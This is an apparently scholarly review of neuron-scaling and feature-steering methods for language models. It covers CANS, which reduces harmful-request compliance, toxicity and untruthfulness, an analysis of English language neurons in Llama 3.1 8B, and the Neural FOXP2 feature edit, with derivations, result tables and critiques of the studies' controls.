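NeuronLLM doubles or zeroes each selected neuron, regardless of how large its score is or what else it does. *CANS* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) multiplies each feed-forward neuron's activation by a separate factor. It strengthens neurons that help the target behaviour, weakens those that hinder it, and makes smaller changes to neurons that matter for ordinary text.

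The method uses two numbers for each neuron. The first, $g_j$, estimates how much the target behaviour would increase if neuron $j$'s factor were raised slightly above 1. To compute it, Wu and colleagues mark certain words in the model's own responses, such as "not ethical" in a refusal, and sum the neuron's activation times the gradient of those words' log-probability. For toxic language, they mark the toxic words and reverse the sign. The second number, $c_j$, measures how much scaling the neuron would change the probabilities of the model's continuations of Wikipedia passages.

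If $\delta_j$ is the change in the factor, the task is to maximise the estimated benefit while keeping the estimated disturbance below a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\text{maximise } \sum_j g_j\,\delta_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{1}{2}\sum_j c_j\,\delta_j^2 \le \varepsilon$$

The best solution makes every $\delta_j$ proportional to $g_j / c_j$. Suppose three neurons have $g = 2, -2, 2$ and $c = 1, 1, 4$, and the limit is 0.18. The factors are then 1.4, 0.6 and 1.1. The third neuron helps as much per unit of change as the first, but the same change uses four times as much of the limit, so its change is a quarter of the size.

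This formula also gives a rough price for changing neurons in one direction only. Substituting the solution into the benefit gives

$$\text{benefit} = \sqrt{2\,\varepsilon\,S}, \qquad S = \sum_j \frac{g_j^2}{c_j}$$

In the example, $S$ is 4 + 4 + 1 = 9 and the benefit is 1.8. If the researcher may only strengthen neurons, she cannot use the second one, so $S$ falls to 5 and the benefit to about 1.34. She can still reach 1.8, but only by allowing 1.8 times as much disturbance. On this account, either direction alone can control the model, but using only one requires more disturbance for the same benefit. The calculation assumes small changes and ignores interactions between neurons, and Wu and colleagues do not say how $S$ divides between the two directions in real models.

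They tested CANS on three behaviours: complying with harmful requests, producing toxic text and giving untruthful answers. Each cell in the table shows the percentage of unwanted outputs, followed by general ability, which is the average score on tests of instruction-following, reasoning and knowledge. For both methods, the figures come from the setting that left the fewest unwanted outputs.

| Behaviour and model | Unchanged | One direction | CANS |
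|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, Llama 3 8B | 14.0 / 68.9 | 1.3 / 60.3 | 1.0 / 65.3 |
| Harmful requests, Qwen3 4B | 15.5 / 74.5 | 1.5 / 71.6 | 1.8 / 73.4 |
| Toxic text, Llama 2 7B | 37.3 / 36.5 | 17.0 / 36.2 | 16.5 / 37.9 |
| Toxic text, Qwen3 4B | 19.2 / 74.5 | 4.3 / 72.8 | 1.0 / 75.0 |
| Untruthful answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 17.8 / 73.1 | 3.3 / 68.8 | 0.8 / 73.0 |
| Untruthful answers, Qwen3 4B | 32.5 / 74.8 | 30.0 / 74.4 | 29.8 / 74.9 |

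CANS nearly eliminated the unwanted behaviour in four of the six cases, usually with little loss of ability. The result for Llama 3.1 8B's untruthful answers may overstate the improvement. The measure counts answers such as "I don't know" as truthful, so the model could have improved its score partly by declining to answer.

The "one direction" column shows a simpler method that Wu and colleagues used for comparison. It multiplies the 8,000 neurons that most promote the marked words (1,000 for untruthful answers) by the same factor, which is above 1 for refusals and true answers and below 1 for toxic words. It does not change the neurons that suppress the marked words.

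The simpler method was enough to control the behaviour in most cases. It stopped almost as many harmful responses as CANS in Llama 3 and slightly more in Qwen3, but it reduced general ability more. In Qwen3, that difference nearly disappears at a slightly weaker setting, where 2.3% of harmful requests succeeded and general ability was 73.5, almost the same as with CANS. In Llama 3, the simpler method still did worse than CANS. At a setting that kept general ability at 65.8, close to the 65.3 of CANS, 5.3% of harmful requests succeeded, compared with 1.0% with CANS.

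We can't tell how much of that difference comes from using both directions. The simpler method also ignores the cost $c_j$, changes far fewer neurons and applies the same factor to all of them, and any of these could explain the extra damage. Wu and colleagues did not run CANS with only the strengthening changes or only the weakening ones, which would only require setting $\delta_j$ to zero for the neurons on one side.

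## Whether the two groups do different jobs: English neurons

To make a model switch from English to French, a researcher has to move it out of English as well as into French. Neurons that help with one may be useless for the other. The best evidence comes from the study that compared the full spread of each neuron's values across English, Chinese, French, Spanish, Vietnamese, Indonesian and Japanese. The researchers divided the English neurons of Llama 3.1 8B by the sign of their average value on English text, then tried to switch the model's output both out of English and into it.

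### Selecting neurons by overlap

For each neuron, the team made a histogram of the gate's values after SiLU in each language, then measured how much each pair of histograms overlapped. If $p_b$ and $q_b$ are the shares of two languages' values that fall in bin $b$, then

$$\text{overlap}(p, q) = \sum_b \min(p_b, q_b)$$

The overlap is 1 if the histograms are identical and 0 if they have no bins in common. Next, the team split the seven languages into the two groups that were furthest apart. They kept the neuron only if every language in one group had a small overlap with every language in the other. The cut-off in Llama was about 0.40, which is the overlap between two bell curves of equal width whose means are about 1.7 standard deviations apart.

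A neuron that separates the languages into two groups is labelled with the smaller group. Of Llama's 458,752 neurons, 2,972 separated a single language from the other six, and 654 separated a group of two or three from the rest.

Reversing the sign of all of a neuron's values doesn't change the overlaps, so this method finds rising and falling neurons equally well. The term "English neuron" therefore covers two very different cases. The gate may be open on English and nearly shut on the other six languages, or it may be the reverse, in which case "non-English neuron" would be just as good a name.

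LAPE, Tang and colleagues' entropy score, is designed to find neurons that are positive only on the target language. Selection by overlap also finds neurons that are negative only on the target language, positive on all seven languages, or negative on all seven.

English turned out to be unlike the other languages. These are averages for some of the single-language neurons in Llama:

| Language | Neurons | Average on that language | Average on the others | Share with a negative average on that language |
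|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 188 | +0.05 | +0.69 | 70% |
| French | 780 | +1.13 | −0.03 | 1% |
| Spanish | 616 | +1.17 | −0.01 | 2% |
| Indonesian | 915 | +1.05 | −0.04 | 0% |

The share for English was 72% in SmolLM3-3B and 63% in Qwen3-4B, while no other language exceeded 9% in any of the three models. French neurons mostly have gates that are open on French and nearly shut on other languages. But English neurons have, on average, lower values on English than on other languages, so many of them are probably non-English neurons.

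### Out of English and into it

The steering test changed two sets of neurons at once. To go from English to French, the team set the English neurons to their average over the other six languages and the French neurons to their average on French. To go from French to English, they swapped the roles of the two languages. For comparison, they also used the neurons that LAPE selects, zeroing those of the source language instead of setting them to an average.

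They repeated this with different groups of English neurons. *Positive-region* neurons have an average above zero on English text, and *negative-region* neurons have an average below zero. Each language had 400 text samples, half from Wikipedia and half from FLORES, and FastText identified the language of the output. The table shows how often the model wrote in the intended language, averaged over the six languages other than English:

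| English neurons changed | Number | Out of English (%) | Into English (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 61 | 1 | 97 |
| Positive-region | 68 | 15 | 96 |
| All negative-region | more than 68 | 75 | 71 |
| Highest-ranked negative-region | 68 | 76 | 43 |

The positive-region neurons were clearly better for switching into English, and the negative-region neurons for switching out of it. The number of neurons can't explain this, because the 68 highest-ranked negative-region neurons also did far better than the 68 positive-region ones at switching out of English. From English to French, the positive-region neurons never succeeded, while the full negative-region group succeeded 90% of the time. From French to English, the positive-region neurons succeeded 98% of the time and the full negative-region group 78%. The positive-region group's 15% average for switching out of English comes entirely from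 Chinese (39%) and Japanese (49%).

A researcher who tested only the switch from French to English might therefore discard the negative-region neurons as unnecessary, while one who tested only the switch from English to French might discard the positive-region neurons. Researchers should test each group in the direction in which they plan to use it.

The figures for switching into English are harder to interpret because the table doesn't show how often the model wrote English when no neurons were changed. Llama often answers in English even when the input is in another language, so some of the 43% may not be due to the negative-region neurons.

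### Is it a separate circuit?

The team concluded that positive-region neurons produce English, while negative-region neurons form a distinct circuit that switches the model to another language. There may be a simpler explanation. Suppose a typical positive-region neuron has a gate value of 1.0 on English and −0.05 elsewhere, and a typical negative-region neuron has −0.1 on English and 1.0 elsewhere. These numbers are invented, but they fit the averages. Patching then has the following effects:

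| Direction | Positive-region neuron | Negative-region neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Out of English | 1.0 → −0.05 (closes) | −0.1 → 1.0 (opens) |
| Into English | −0.05 → 1.0 (opens) | 1.0 → −0.1 (closes) |

In both directions, the more successful group is the one whose gates open. Opening a gate lets a neuron write to the residual stream, while closing one only removes a contribution similar to what other neurons may be making. If this is right, the negative-region neurons move the model out of English because they take the *positive* values they usually have on other languages. Their negative values on English may do little by themselves.

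One could test the simpler explanation by separating neurons that are negative on all seven languages from those that are negative only on English. The gates of the first group never open much, so if the explanation is correct, these neurons should be poor at switching the model out of English.

### Negative-region neurons and bottom-k neurons

Negative-region neurons differ from bottom-k neurons because the sign of the activation defines the first group and the sign of the correlation defines the second. Of the five invented neurons, B is a negative-region neuron for French but ranks near the top by AP, while E is a positive-region neuron that ranks near the bottom. Only C is both negative-region and bottom-k.

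In Llama, the two groups probably overlap a great deal for English. A neuron that is nearly shut on English and open on the other six languages has lower values on English than on any of them, which is required to reach the bottom of the AP ranking. The steering test therefore gives some indirect support for changing bottom-k neurons to steer the model away from English, although it doesn't test an AP ranking.

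The division by sign also depends on recording the gate. At the gate-times-up product, the sign of a neuron's activation is arbitrary, so dividing neurons by sign there would make the groups partly arbitrary. Selection by overlap doesn't have this problem. When the team selected neurons at the product but still patched them at the gate, the ratio of damage in the target language to damage in other languages fell from 274 to 194 in Llama. For LAPE, it fell from 23 to 4.5. The product gives LAPE little information for telling languages apart, because it is positive about half the time in every language.

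### Changing both groups

The main steering table has no row in which both groups of English neurons change, but an appendix reports experiments that included English neurons of both signs. These used 200 FLORES samples per language. One version changed only the single-language neurons, and another also changed the neurons shared by two or three languages. The success rates for Llama were:

| Neurons changed | Out of English (%) | Into English (%) |
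|---|---|---|
| LAPE | 0.5 | 99.8 |
| Single-language | 58.9 | 99.8 |
| Single-language and shared | 86.5 | 100 |

The combined group, which included the shared neurons, did better in both directions than either sign group alone. This advantage is uncertain because the texts differed and the combined group was larger. It also varied by language. From English to French, the combined group and the full negative-region group both succeeded 90% of the time. For Japanese, the combined group succeeded 96% of the time and the full negative-region group 71%.

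The second row suggests that getting the model to stop using English is not enough to make it use the target language. Changing only single-language neurons produced French 97% of the time and Vietnamese 93%, but Japanese only 6% and Chinese never. The team had found just 27 neurons specific to Chinese, because 93% of Llama's Chinese neurons were shared, mostly with Japanese. Including the shared neurons raised the rates to 89% for Chinese and 96% for Japanese. But this also added 76 English neurons shared with other languages, so the increase can't be attributed to the target-language neurons alone.

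Another result suggests that LAPE fails because of the English neurons. Using the same LAPE neurons for Chinese, the team could switch Llama to Chinese from Japanese, Vietnamese, Indonesian, Spanish and French between 65% and 91% of the time, but never from English. LAPE finds only 61 English neurons and misses most of those in the negative region. The failure could also arise because Llama tends more strongly to continue in English than in other languages.

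In Qwen3-4B, however, LAPE neurons switched the model from English to Chinese 90% of the time and to Japanese 99% of the time, though rarely to Spanish, Vietnamese or Indonesian. As before, a switch counts if the model wrote in the right language, whether or not the text made sense.

### Does the distance moved explain the effect?

The team selected neurons whose distributions were far apart, so mean patching shifts them a long way, and shifting any neurons that far might disrupt the model. To test this, the team picked equal numbers of random neurons from the same layers and shifted them by the same number of standard deviations, between 1.6 and 2.2 depending on the language. They then measured how much the model's average loss per token increased on text in the target language.

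In Llama, patching the selected neurons raised the loss by 1.198 on average over the seven languages, which multiplies perplexity by about 3.3. Shifting the random neurons raised it by only 0.013, or about 1.3% in perplexity, and harmed the other languages just as much. For English alone, the increases were 1.466 and 0.010. SmolLM3-3B gave similar results.

This is good evidence that the choice of neurons matters, but the control doesn't fully match the size of the intervention. It shifts the selected and random neurons by the same number of standard deviations, while the change in the residual stream depends on how much each neuron's value changes and on the length of its output vector. If the selected neurons have wider distributions than the random ones, the same number of standard deviations changes the stream more. A stricter control would match the size of the change in the stream.

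The experiment also measured damage to the model's ability in a language, not success in switching to one. The damage extended to school maths problems in English, where patching the 188 English neurons lowered Llama's accuracy by 12 percentage points, compared with 0.4 points for LAPE's 61 neurons.

### Why zeroing makes English neurons look unimportant

A researcher who zeroed these 188 neurons instead of mean patching them would have reached the opposite conclusion. The table shows how much each method raised Llama's loss:

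| Language | Zeroing | Mean patching |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.011 | 1.466 |
| French | 0.297 | 1.208 |
| Spanish | 0.165 | 1.843 |
| Indonesian | 0.419 | 0.605 |

On English text, a typical English neuron is within about half a standard deviation of zero, so zeroing barely changes its value. Mean patching changes it more, because the neuron's average on other languages is about 1.6 standard deviations from its average on English. The invented negative-region neuron, which averages −0.1 on English and 1.0 elsewhere, moves by 0.1 when zeroed and by 1.1 when mean patched. Zeroing leaves it nearly shut, as it normally is on English, while mean patching opens it.

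The team describe English as the exception and say the two methods had fairly similar effects on other languages. But for Spanish in Llama, mean patching did about eleven times as much damage as zeroing. This is surprising because the Spanish neurons average −0.01 on other languages, so the two methods should set most of them to nearly the same value.

The difference may come from the roughly 12 Spanish neurons, about 2% of the 616, that have a negative average on Spanish. If their gates are open on other languages, mean patching would open them and zeroing would not. Almost none of the Indonesian neurons have a negative average on Indonesian, and the two methods differ much less for Indonesian. Patching those Spanish neurons separately would show whether this is the reason.

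### Promoting one language and suppressing another

In the *Language Arithmetics* experiments, raising the target language's neurons succeeded about 12 percentage points more often when the source language's neurons were also switched off. The benefit was similar with another way of raising the target's neurons, which added the difference between their average activation on the target language and on the other 20 languages. Applied to the 5% of neurons with the lowest LAPE, this method succeeded 37.5% of the time alone and 51.2% of the time with the source neurons switched off.

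Those are averages over 21 source languages, so they are weak evidence about English in particular. The comparison also has no row for suppression alone, but a separate experiment tested it by switching off the neurons of one major language after another while the model answered 70 English questions. With the English and French neurons off, Llama answered mainly in Russian, with some answers in Italian, Spanish and Arabic. Some English answers remained even after many languages' neurons were off. Suppression alone can therefore make a model switch from English to another language, but it doesn't let the researcher choose French as that language.

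It also required extreme values, because zeroing the neurons did not have the desired effect. The experimenters set them to −1 in Llama and −2.5 in Mistral Nemo. The gate value after SiLU can't normally fall below about −0.28, so these settings make a neuron write the opposite of what it would write with an open gate, and more strongly than a negative gate normally could.

This fits the finding that most English neurons have negative averages on English. LAPE found only 61 English neurons in Llama when selecting 1% of all neurons, and 151 when selecting 5%, compared with 269 and 1,786 for French. Zeroing such a small group may be too weak to stop the model from writing English. Mean patching succeeded by setting the negative-region neurons to values they ordinarily have on other languages.

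Saha, Joshi and colleagues (2026) combined promotion and suppression in Neural FOXP2, a method designed to make Llama 3 8B begin its replies in Hindi or Spanish when the prompt didn't specify a language. They changed *features* instead of neurons. A feature is a direction in the residual stream that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to detect. ReLU keeps each feature's value at or above zero.

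They selected features that met two conditions. The feature had to be more active on Hindi text than on English text with the same meaning, and increasing it slightly had to make Hindi tokens more probable relative to English ones. This excludes features whose values fall with Hindi. If $z$ is the list of selected feature values, the edit is approximately

$$z' = z + \lambda P\mu - \beta\,\frac{z \cdot \mu_{\text{en}}}{|\mu_{\text{en}}|^2}\,\mu_{\text{en}}$$

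Here $\mu$ is the average change from English to Hindi text, $P$ keeps only its most consistent directions, and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ is the average of $z$ on prompts that don't specify a language. $\lambda$ sets the strength of the push, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the suppression.

Saha and colleagues measured the result by subtracting the total probability of English tokens from that of Hindi tokens at the start of the reply. The edit raised this difference from −0.55 to +0.30, while editing the same number of random features raised it only to −0.49. For Spanish, the full edit raised the corresponding difference from −0.52 to +0.30.

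In their main comparison, they remove the restriction to selected features, the restriction to consistent directions, or the choice of layers, but never only the push or only the suppression. When tuning the method, they considered $\beta = 0$, which leaves only the push, but they don't include its result in the comparison. They warn that a push alone may make other languages more likely and that suppression alone may cause refusals or less useful answers, but they give no figures for either.

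There is also reason to doubt that the suppression term helps. None of the feature values are negative, so the term can only lower the selected features. But Saha and colleagues selected those features because *raising* them favours Hindi. If raising a feature by 1 increases Hindi's advantage by 0.1, then lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 reduces that advantage by about 0.02. Unless the features interact strongly, the suppression term as written should work against the first half of the edit. To suppress English directly, the method would have to lower features that promote English, but its selection rule excludes them.
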